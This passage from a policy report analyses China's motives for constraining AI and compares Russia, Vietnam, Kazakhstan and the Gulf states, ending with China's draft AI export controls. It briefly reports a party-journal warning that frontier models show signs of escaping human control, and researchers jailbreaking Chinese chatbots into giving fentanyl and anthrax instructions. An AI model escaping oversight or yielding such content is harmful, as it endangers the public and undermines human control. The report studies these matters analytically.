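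Zhang's argument fits the retreat of 2023 well. It is harder to reconcile with Zhipu's complaint to investors that half a dozen or more AI regulations are a substantial burden. Both can be right if the rules regulate physical dangers lightly but information strictly. In any case, her argument explains why China constrains AI so little, so it can't also explain the constraints that remain.

Growth is also partly a political aim. Singer told the *New York Times* that growth matters so much to the party's legitimacy that the party doesn't want AI rules to stall it or scare off investors.

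### Jobs

The economic explanation is most plausible for jobs, because worry about employment gives officials an economic reason to restrain AI. In early 2024, Sheehan asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by how much they worried about them over the coming decade, and they ranked the effect on jobs sixth. In a similar survey in early 2026, it ranked second, virtually tied with misinformation, which ranked first. Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific", and a dozen people can't represent a government's views, but the change matches what he sees in policy documents.

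Sheehan traces much of it to the city of Wuhan, where Baidu began rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. In June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument became a top trending topic on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike by hailing the driverless cars and cancelling at the last minute. He could find no record of it online, so it may never have happened, or censors may have removed the evidence.

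Several people in Chinese AI policy independently told him that the Wuhan affair made officials take job losses seriously, but he mentions no resulting cap on driverless taxis. Regulators did slow approvals for some self-driving systems in 2025, after a crash killed three university students in a Xiaomi car that was using its assisted-driving mode. They were responding to road deaths, so the slowdown is better evidence that China constrains AI to protect the public than that it does so to manage the economy.

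The documents that followed were cautious. The government's "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, also called for "employment risk assessments". A national standard then explained how to do these assessments, which are voluntary for companies. In January 2026 the human resources ministry promised a policy on AI and employment, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete.

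The firmest action he describes is a Beijing labour arbitrator's ruling against a company that had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job. The city's human resources bureau publicised the ruling. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if there is a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract rested. The company said that the rise of AI was such a change, but the arbitrator disagreed. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua explained that such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the parties' control, and that a company that adopts AI has chosen to do so.

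Sheehan guesses that the authorities see rulings like this as a way to slow the transition and gain time. The rulings also help workers at little cost to the government, since the employer pays. That may suit Xi Jinping, who has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". But an arbitration decision applies to only one dispute. Sheehan is also unsure whether the rest of the government shares the bureau's view, or whether companies under competitive pressure could keep paying people whose work they have automated.

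By November 2026, the NDRC was still mostly promising to monitor the risk of AI replacing workers. At the agency's press conference on 3 November, the official Wang Ruomeng promised stronger monitoring, early warnings and a basic social safety net, according to the news report *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing workers?") (Zhou [周], 2026). Wang also wanted to add new occupations, such as model trainer and data annotator, to the national list.

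At the same event, Wang described how the government would push AI further into the economy. According to *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (Han [韩], 2026), the first targets include dangerous, dirty or exhausting work in mining, at heights and in disaster relief. Starting there should cause less resentment than starting with taxi drivers. This approach manages the effects of deployment without limiting deployment itself.

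The worry about jobs is also partly political. According to Sheehan, officials fear collective action and now also public anxiety itself. A headline in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* said that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable.

### Warnings about losing control

Chinese officials and their advisers have also begun to talk about dangers that have little to do with jobs or censorship. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s.

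The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures have good access to the government. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Several appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

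But the association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backs it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. The arrangement lets China take part without imposing safety requirements that might hold back its own developers.

Similar language now appears in national guidance. The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 covers loss of control as well as more familiar problems, and includes a blunt passage about falling demand for traditional labour.

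In January 2026, Xi Jinping told party leaders at a study session that China must not let AI "spiral out of control" and should anticipate and prevent problems. He also compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and called it an "epoch-making" revolution. Xi was asking officials for both speed and caution, and they could cite the speech to justify either.

The NDRC's plan of 3 November 2026 is more specific. Zhou reports that the agency wants to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical norms for a system's whole life cycle. Developers and operators would promptly disclose safety risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Sina Finance's (新浪财经) *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said that no company, industry or country could deal with the problem alone.

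The plan would also help industry. New requirements would come with transition periods and advice on reducing the cost of compliance. Companies could try out products in regulatory "sandboxes", supervised settings with more room for error, and officials would periodically review the rules and change those that no longer fit. The agency promising stricter safety standards is also responsible for growth, and Wang's colleague Ren Zhongbao told the same press conference that emerging "pillar industries" could double their output to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the current five-year plan.

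The strongest warning came two weeks later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan adds, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The essay asks governments to make sure that AI always remains under human control.

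jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers think it may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which would make the passage less dramatic. The next words are about human survival, however, so the looser reading doesn't change much.

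Qing Yuan's long essay gives far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, the slowness of international negotiations, and export controls by unnamed countries than to this passage. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not call for slower development. Still, the editors seem to have meant the warning. Eleven days later they published a shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which kept the sentence about human survival but left out the request for room to experiment.

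### Statements or duties?

None of these warnings imposes a duty on developers. CnAISDA has no power over companies, the framework is guidance, and Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay only address officials and readers. The NDRC's plan could become law, but Caixin's (财新网) *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law. A company that wants to release Willow must file it and control its political answers, but the warnings would not require anyone to check whether Willow could escape control.

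The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, thinks foreign scientists have been too impressed by such statements. In late 2025, its researchers tested Chinese chatbots with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave them instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried just one of the prompts on its service.

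These were informal tests of a few models, and newer models may do better. But DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that such tricks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba operate under the same Chinese rules, so the difference between them suggests that those rules did not set a high minimum standard for this kind of safety.

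The group also points to China's commitment to open-weight models. Regulators who prioritised frontier risks would have good reason to limit the release of the most capable models. Xi has moved in the other direction, and commentators in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* read his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as a firm defence of openness. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Beijing might allow its release with minimal intervention, which the piece calls "a continuation of laissez faire".

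Safety language can also serve commercial purposes. According to an official expert commentary quoted by the China Media Project, the Cyberspace Administration's safety framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. This motive is economic, but it concerns foreign customers, so it lends little support to the claim that China's reasons are domestic.

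As the sceptics say, China's statements on frontier AI safety impose no duties yet. But they may do so later, because Chinese technology rules often start out vague. Sheehan gives the example of labels on AI-generated content. A 2021 regulation first required them, but officials hardly enforced it. Later rules and standards refined the requirement until it was precise in the autumn of 2025. If frontier safety took as long, the guidance of September 2025 would become firm rules around 2029.

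China has also been slow to act on some of its promises. At a meeting in July 2024, the party's senior officials called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months passed without clear signs of a government institution for it. The NDRC now wants to speed up the general AI law that the government put off after ChatGPT came out.

### Threats from abroad

Fear of foreign states explains some constraints that the other reasons don't. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Provincial officials reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. These measures keep people and knowledge inside China, but they don't make DeepSeek's chatbot safer or more obedient.

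Officials also connect foreign threats with political control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in the Cyberspace Administration's journal on six risks from AI. The first was the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated by Martin, 2026, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen wrote that "hostile forces" use generative AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

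An intelligence chief could be expected to write about enemies, so the essay is weak evidence of what the whole leadership thinks. It does show that the people who enforce a rule against forbidden content can see it as defence against foreigners. The fear has not made Beijing want to slow AI development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the warnings and the rejection in the same week.

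### How strong is each explanation?

Official texts are a poor guide to motive because they usually name every aim at once. The *Interim Measures* promise to give equal importance to development and security. Sheehan tentatively suggests that officials used this phrase around 2014 to demand more attention to security, but that by 2023 the same phrase signalled more attention to development.

"Social stability", which the University of Turku describes as central to China's approach, is just as vague. It could refer to dissidents, unemployed drivers or victims of a faulty car. Evidence from inside the government would reveal motives better, but little of it gets out. Sheehan reports a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng, a former head of the NDRC, became worried about AI and jobs and commissioned a study, but warns readers to take it with "substantial salt". Officials' enforcement decisions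 and the concessions they make under pressure are more reliable evidence of their motives than what they write.

By that standard, the evidence for political control as a motive is strong. It explains most of what the binding rules on public AI services require. Regulators also kept the central requirement, control of what the public sees, when they eased others in 2023, while the economy was weak and companies were lobbying hard.

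There is strong evidence that economic management affects when China constrains its AI systems and how leniently, but only weak evidence that it is the main reason for constraint. Growing worry about jobs could change this, but so far it has led only to an arbitration ruling, voluntary assessments and promises to monitor the problem.

There is moderate evidence that China constrains AI to protect the public from everyday harms, such as car crashes and dependence on companion chatbots. The evidence that it does so to guard against frontier risks is weak but growing. Xi and the party's own journal now warn of these risks, but China has not yet imposed duties to address them. Defence against foreign states is a good explanation for how China treats leading researchers, but a poor one for its rules on ordinary chatbots.

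The AI law that the NDRC has promised will be better evidence of China's motives than more speeches. If the law requires developers to test frontier models for loss of control, and officials keep that requirement through a year of weak economic growth, the case that China constrains AI to protect the public will be much stronger.

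## Do other authoritarian governments follow the same pattern?

Russia's approach is closest to China's, because it ties state support for an AI model to a test of political values. Vietnam, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia mostly want to build an AI industry or attract one. All five governments have promoted AI far more than they have restrained it, for economic reasons. The main exception is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia accept strict limits from Washington because they want American chips.

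### Russia's bargain with developers

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first AI law on 26 July 2026. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, and its duties for developers take effect in March 2027. According to the State Duma's announcement (2026), the law is meant to prioritize the development of domestic AI. It covers general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, or weights. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, call this threshold crude because it includes small models that run on local hardware as well as the largest ones.

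A developer can apply for one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national". Both require Russian control of the company, Russian-owned data centres inside the country, and a government check that the model conforms to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must do every stage of the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence.

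In return, the developer can get state support and may train the model on lawfully obtained copyrighted works. The government can also reserve some uses for sovereign and national models, which may give the developer a protected market. Only developers of sovereign and national models have to secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep documents for assessing their safety, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), from sl.legal, adds that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties.

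A Moscow start-up that improved a Chinese open-weight model and sold it as a chatbot would need to pass Russia's values test only if it wanted the model to have sovereign or national status. Russia's ordinary speech laws would apply either way. If the government reserves ministry work for sovereign and national models, the start-up would have to pass the test to compete for it. A Shanghai start-up could not opt out in the same way, because China requires a filing for any ordinary public chatbot.

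Russian officials, like Chinese officials in 2023, retreated from a stricter draft, and the requirements they kept are good evidence of their priorities. The March 2026 draft covered the whole AI market. It would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026). Federal security bodies would also have verified a category of "trusted" models, which Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) says the authorities intended for government and critical infrastructure. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government heavily criticised the draft. By June officials had narrowed the bill to large models and dropped the trusted category, but kept the requirements on ownership, data centres and values.

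Some of the security checks may return by decree. Kuteynikov and Popovets cite a report in the newspaper *Vedomosti* that the digital ministry is drafting the test procedure with the FSB (Russia's domestic security service) and the country's technical-security agency. Accredited laboratories would question each model and try to bypass its safeguards. Officials also plan to turn the list of traditional values from a presidential decree into a benchmark.

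Russia's deputy digital minister, Alexander Shoitov, said in April that AI should have censorship mechanisms that block certain questions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The think tank also cites a 2025 study that found Russian models often refused to answer queries. The refusals predate the law, so existing speech restrictions and companies' own caution may already have had much of the effect the values test is meant to have.

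Sanctions explain much of the rest. Russia imported 84 percent fewer graphics processors and other AI-related chips in 2024 than before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, although this figure omits some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development, said it was looking for Chinese chips. Much Russian AI software also draws on Chinese models. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also build on Qwen. Sberbank trains its GigaChat model from scratch, but on an architecture modelled on DeepSeek's.

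A law that demanded full independence would therefore have excluded most of Russia's leading developers, which is probably why the national category exists. Foreign models also remain legal. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) reports that if the government reserves a sector for domestic models, systems in that sector that already use foreign models can keep using them until September 2032, provided the data stays in Russia.

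Russia sought technological independence before the current sanctions. A 2015 law set up a register of domestic software, with a similar limit on foreign ownership and a preference in state purchasing, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The sanctions made this policy more urgent, but so far they have led to greater dependence on China.

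Russia's main concerns are thus political control and dependence on other countries. The goal of economic growth explains the subsidies and the plan to sell Russian models in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but not the values test. Public safety is a small part of the law. For example, users have a right to label AI-generated audio and video but don't have to, whereas China requires labelling.

### European forms in Vietnam and Kazakhstan

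Vietnam, a one-party communist state, followed the European Union rather than China in its AI law. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing, finds that Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU's AI Act. The official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports this. Companies must classify their systems as low, medium or high risk and notify the science ministry of those that are medium or high risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before use. The prime minister will list the systems that need an outside assessor, and companies may assess the rest themselves.

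Vietnam did not copy the EU's duties for developers of frontier models. Its law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help build. A hospital's diagnostic system could therefore need an assessment, while the developer of the general-purpose model underneath it would have no special duties.

The law's stated aim is growth, and its contents largely match that aim. Ten articles deal with infrastructure, data, funding and industry, compared with seven on classifying and managing risk. Small companies can get vouchers for computing power, and a national fund will accept the risk that projects fail. The government has not yet set penalties under the law. Systems in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are in health, education or finance.

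Vietnam's second concern is dependence on foreign technology. Important applications in essential sectors will have to run on national AI infrastructure once the prime minister lists them. Political control is less visible in the law, which forbids fabricated content that could seriously harm national security or public order, as well as any use of AI that other laws prohibit. The second ban applies Vietnam's existing limits on speech to AI, though it doesn't mention them.

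Kazakhstan's law is shorter and even more open about its economic purpose. Under Article 3 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), regulation aims to develop AI and spread its use in order to improve people's lives and "increase economic efficiency". The responsible ministry said the law would help attract international investment, according to Asia IP's *Kazakhstan now has an AI law*.

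Kazakhstan's law does require owners of AI systems to manage the systems' risks and label synthetic content. Like the EU, it bans systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them on their social behaviour. But other laws can create exceptions to the social scoring ban, so the state can exempt itself later. Owners are also responsible for ensuring that their systems' outputs comply with Kazakh law, including its existing speech restrictions, much as they are under Vietnam's law.

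Kazakhstan's law classifies AI systems by what would happen if they broke down or stopped. This works well for software that runs a power grid but badly for a frontier model. A chatbot whose failure would do little harm could count as minimal risk even if it reliably helped users make a nerve agent. A separate duty to consider foreseeable misuse might prevent this, but owners classify their own systems. The law also defines a class of highly autonomous systems, whose decisions no human can correct or cancel, and leaves the rules for them to other legislation.

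Neither law contains a clause on job losses. Vietnam's bars AI from replacing "human authority and responsibility", but that clause is about who makes decisions. Both governments want economic growth from AI, and they pursue it mainly through subsidies and shared computing power. The restrictions are weaker evidence of their motives, because the drafters may have copied a clause from EU law only because they were using it as a model.

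### Light rules and borrowed limits in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have no general AI law. Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE* notes that existing laws fill the gap in the UAE. The law firm HSF Kramer says one of these, a 2021 decree on rumours and cybercrime, covers all forms of electronic information systems. The UAE can therefore punish forbidden speech made with AI without an AI-specific law.

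The UAE's official statements are mostly about prosperity. The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists outcomes that begin with innovation and investment and end with a better place in global rankings. In June 2026 the country announced a single federal authority for AI and data that will report to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The new authority could lead to firmer rules.

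In Saudi Arabia's national development plan, Vision 2030, 66 of the 96 strategic objectives concern AI and data, according to Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia*. The government's guideline on generative AI is not binding. In 2026 the Saudi AI authority consulted on a Responsible AI Policy for public bodies, companies and individuals. The consultation was part of what DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) calls a "flurry" of new policies and consultations.

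The most unusual Saudi proposal, a draft law of April 2025, would loosen the state's control by letting foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, in "data embassies". Saudi authorities could still intervene if they saw a threat to national interests, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*. The government has not enacted the draft, but its willingness to propose giving up some jurisdiction to attract data centres suggests that control is not its overriding concern.

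Both countries accept much stricter limits from the United States than they set themselves. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met tough security and reporting requirements. These conditions protect American technology from other states, especially China, but do little to protect people in Riyadh from bad chatbot advice.

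The Gulf also best fits the claim that authoritarian governments constrain AI for economic reasons. The two governments accept the constraints because they want the chips for their economies, but the United States wrote those constraints for its own security.

### Democracies have economic motives too

Economic motives shape AI rules in democracies as well as under these governments. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump then told agencies to remove policies that hindered American leadership in AI. The EU has proposed delaying its rules on high-risk uses, and Japan's AI law is mainly a plan for promoting the technology.

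Politicians in democracies also worry about jobs. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills, strongly supported by the drivers' union, that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Wuhan's taxi drivers did not get a cap on driverless cars either, so the outcomes were similar in the two systems.

Other differences between countries, such as dependence on foreign technology, explain some of the rules better than the type of government does. *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) analyses "AI sovereignty" as an authoritarian vision that now shapes global AI governance. But South Korea, a democracy, also funds domestic models to avoid relying on foreign ones. Russia's ownership rules are stricter than South Korea's policy, and sanctions could explain much of that difference.

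Having frontier developers also matters, because it gives a government something to regulate. None of the five states has binding rules specific to frontier models, but neither do Japan and the United Kingdom. This explanation is incomplete, since the EU and South Korea regulate frontier models that come mostly from abroad. Wealth explains little, since the Gulf monarchies are much richer per person than Vietnam but have fewer AI rules, while the EU is rich and has some of the most demanding rules.

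Regime type seems to make a difference in one area, control over what models say about politics. China and Russia have both written official values into their AI rules. The nearest American equivalent is a July 2025 order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". Like Russia's test, it makes political acceptability a condition of government business. But it applies only to what agencies buy, and American companies can challenge the government in independent courts.

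China and Russia are also the two states in the group that face broad Western chip controls, so hostility towards the West might explain their values rules as well as authoritarianism does. This explanation is weaker for China, whose rule requiring algorithms to promote "positive energy" took effect seven months before the American chip controls of October 2022. The other four authoritarian states have not written a comparable values test, perhaps because their general speech laws already serve that purpose.

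The six authoritarian states compared here, including China, are too few to separate these causes, and the comparison omits dozens of others, such as Iran and Belarus. The six are also not independent cases, because Vietnam borrowed from Europe, Russia builds on Chinese models, and the Gulf states accept conditions from Washington. Only China has several developers near the frontier, so comparing the six cannot show whether China regulates as it does because it is authoritarian or because it has a large AI industry.

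## Does China guard its AI against foreign governments?

China guards its AI against foreign buyers more visibly than against foreign spies. Since late 2025, officials have reversed the sale of a start-up to Meta, reportedly required some AI staff to ask permission to travel, and drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies. But Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, and any foreign government can download them.

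### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. They invited comments until 15 November. The proposal would add these technologies to a catalogue, kept since 2001, of civilian technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other civilian technologies freely once they register the contract (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*).

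The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 outright. The ban would cover AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data. It would also cover powerful agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, if they are built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

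The other 26 technologies would need a licence. According to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the "AI ban", a large model would need one if it took at least 10^26 operations to train (also California's threshold), has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also restrict agent systems that can run 60 agents at once or use 200 outside tools, chip designs at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

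The ministry has not named any models. By Rong's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item review of the draft, says the ranking comes from mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This suggests that the rule is meant to protect a technological lead rather than to contain dangerous models, since a model that slips from tenth place to eleventh is released from control even though it can write malware as well as before. The ministry also promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced.

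### What counts as leaving China

The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave a simple test for whether the controls apply, which is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app, online software or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
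| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence |
| New release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

When a foreign customer uses a model through a programming interface, the weights can stay on a server in China and the customer receives only answers. The developer can also cut that customer off, which it can't do to someone who holds a copy of the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches the more sensitive transfers. The exemption leaves a gap, because a foreign rival could still distill a Chinese model from its answers.

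Oddly, China restricts installing a model on a foreign customer's servers more tightly than publishing its weights. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use Rowan, a hypothetical unreleased Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The bank can use it online without a licence. To install Rowan on the bank's own servers, the developer must apply for a licence, which officials might refuse. But if the developer publishes Rowan's weights, the licence is automatic, and both the bank and the American NSA can then install the model themselves.

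The control is stricter about selling AI to one bank than about giving it away to everyone, so it is a poor way to keep AI secret. It makes more sense as a way for officials to learn what is leaving the country and keep the option of stopping it. The spokesperson said automatic licensing lets companies export more or less as soon as they apply, but officials could later make the same licence harder to get without creating a new system.

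One part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. The requirement covers deals already under way, and companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. The form asks for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, which are hard to specify for a file that anyone may download.

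Registration seems to be quick, and it is not a licence. On 23 October the developer MiniMax announced that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models, according to Yicai's (第一财经) *MINIMAX* (2026). Some of those models were not out yet, so the ministry had early notice of them. Registration had delayed the company by at most a week.

### Companies, people and chips

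Beijing had already blocked the sale of an AI start-up to a foreign buyer, even though the start-up had moved to Singapore. Manus, which makes AI agents, became famous in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff there that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Rong recounts that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the economic planning agency's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

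The company remained within Beijing's reach after moving to Singapore. A research institute at Fudan University mocked the approach as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins before a sale. According to Rong, the new outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 control the companies' "bodies and shares", while the export catalogue defines which technologies are worth controlling.

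This reach hurts China diplomatically. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called China's stance on export controls in Southeast Asia puzzling, since Beijing needs the region more as its relations with Washington worsen.

Officials also restrict travel by AI workers. The passport rules at DeepSeek were an early case, and by May 2026 the practice had spread. Business Today (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some employees of Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies need official approval before travelling abroad. The rule covers founders, senior researchers and executives, and officials reportedly choose them by their importance to national technology priorities rather than by job title. Keeping researchers at home prevents them from being questioned at foreign airports and makes it harder for foreign companies to recruit them, so the limits protect Chinese employers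 as well as state secrets.

Another worry is that a foreign state might sabotage or switch off the chips that Chinese AI depends on. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Suspicion of American chips also helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers find customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure on Nvidia comes from fear of sabotage.

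These new controls apply to owners who want to send their technology abroad, so they would do little to stop a foreign agent from stealing a model's weights. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's explanation of it covers how developers should store weights or vet staff. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Chinese AI companies do have general duties under the country's cybersecurity law, and the state may help them in ways it doesn't publicise.

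### Why publish the weights at all?

Keeping AI researchers at home to guard their know-how is fairly consistent with publishing the models they build. The published weights don't include the training data, the code, the record of failed experiments, or the people who ran them, and someone building the next model needs those more than the last model's weights.

Some contradiction remains. The draft treats the largest models themselves as restricted technology, and finished models are useful to rivals. Russian companies, for example, have built commercial products on Alibaba's models.

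Chinese companies publish their models partly to win foreign users. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says the freedom to download and customise Chinese models has helped them spread abroad, and AsiaOne also credits low prices and improving quality. Publishing probably also helps companies reach foreign customers who distrust servers in China, since those customers can run the models on their own servers. It probably helps developers that can't buy enough advanced chips too, because users who download a model supply the chips to run it, which leaves the developer with fewer users to serve.

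The state benefits too. According to TechRepublic, Beijing has promoted open development for years to expand its influence abroad. The commerce ministry promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and says it wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. In August 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a plan through 2030 to help digital and AI companies compete internationally, which the research firm Trivium China discussed on its podcast.

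But a company that gives its model away loses some of the income it could earn from it. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed. According to Rong, Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, and DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan. Investors putting in that much money may ask why the best product is free. This pressure is not decisive, since MiniMax is already listed in Hong Kong and still publishes its weights.

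In July 2026 it looked as if the Chinese government might limit foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The commerce ministry had spent a month discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The limits could have covered open-weight models, closed models and models not yet released, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* described further ideas, such as restricting foreign access to training data and limiting the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips abroad. Companies warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and hurt them in foreign markets.

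The October draft is milder than the rules described in the July reports. It would automatically license new open releases and companies that send chip designs abroad for manufacture. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand. This loosely resembles the 2023 retreat on chatbot rules, but the July reports relied on unnamed sources, and officials may never have settled on anything stricter.

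Before October, nobody needed the commerce ministry's permission to publish a large model. Under the draft, developers would need it, even if the ministry always gave it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written in July, advised businesses that rely on Chinese models to keep a backup and to stop assuming that every new release will come with downloadable weights. It expected the first real sign of change to be how the big developers release their next models. MiniMax's registration in October suggests that open releases are continuing.

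### Security, industry or bargaining?

The ministry first justifies the controls on security grounds. Its spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure, and that the technology could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The spokesperson also said the controls should help keep AI under human control. These reasons explain the bans on malicious code and defence agents, but they don't explain the inclusion of solar panels well, although the ministry points out that the panels also have military uses.

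Industrial policy explains more of the catalogue. In June 2026, before the AI additions, Trivium China (2026) described it as "routine industrial policy, not economic warfare" and distinguished it from the controls China uses for geopolitical ends. The previous revision, in July 2025, added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, this was a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. That fits Singer and Sheehan's argument that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong.

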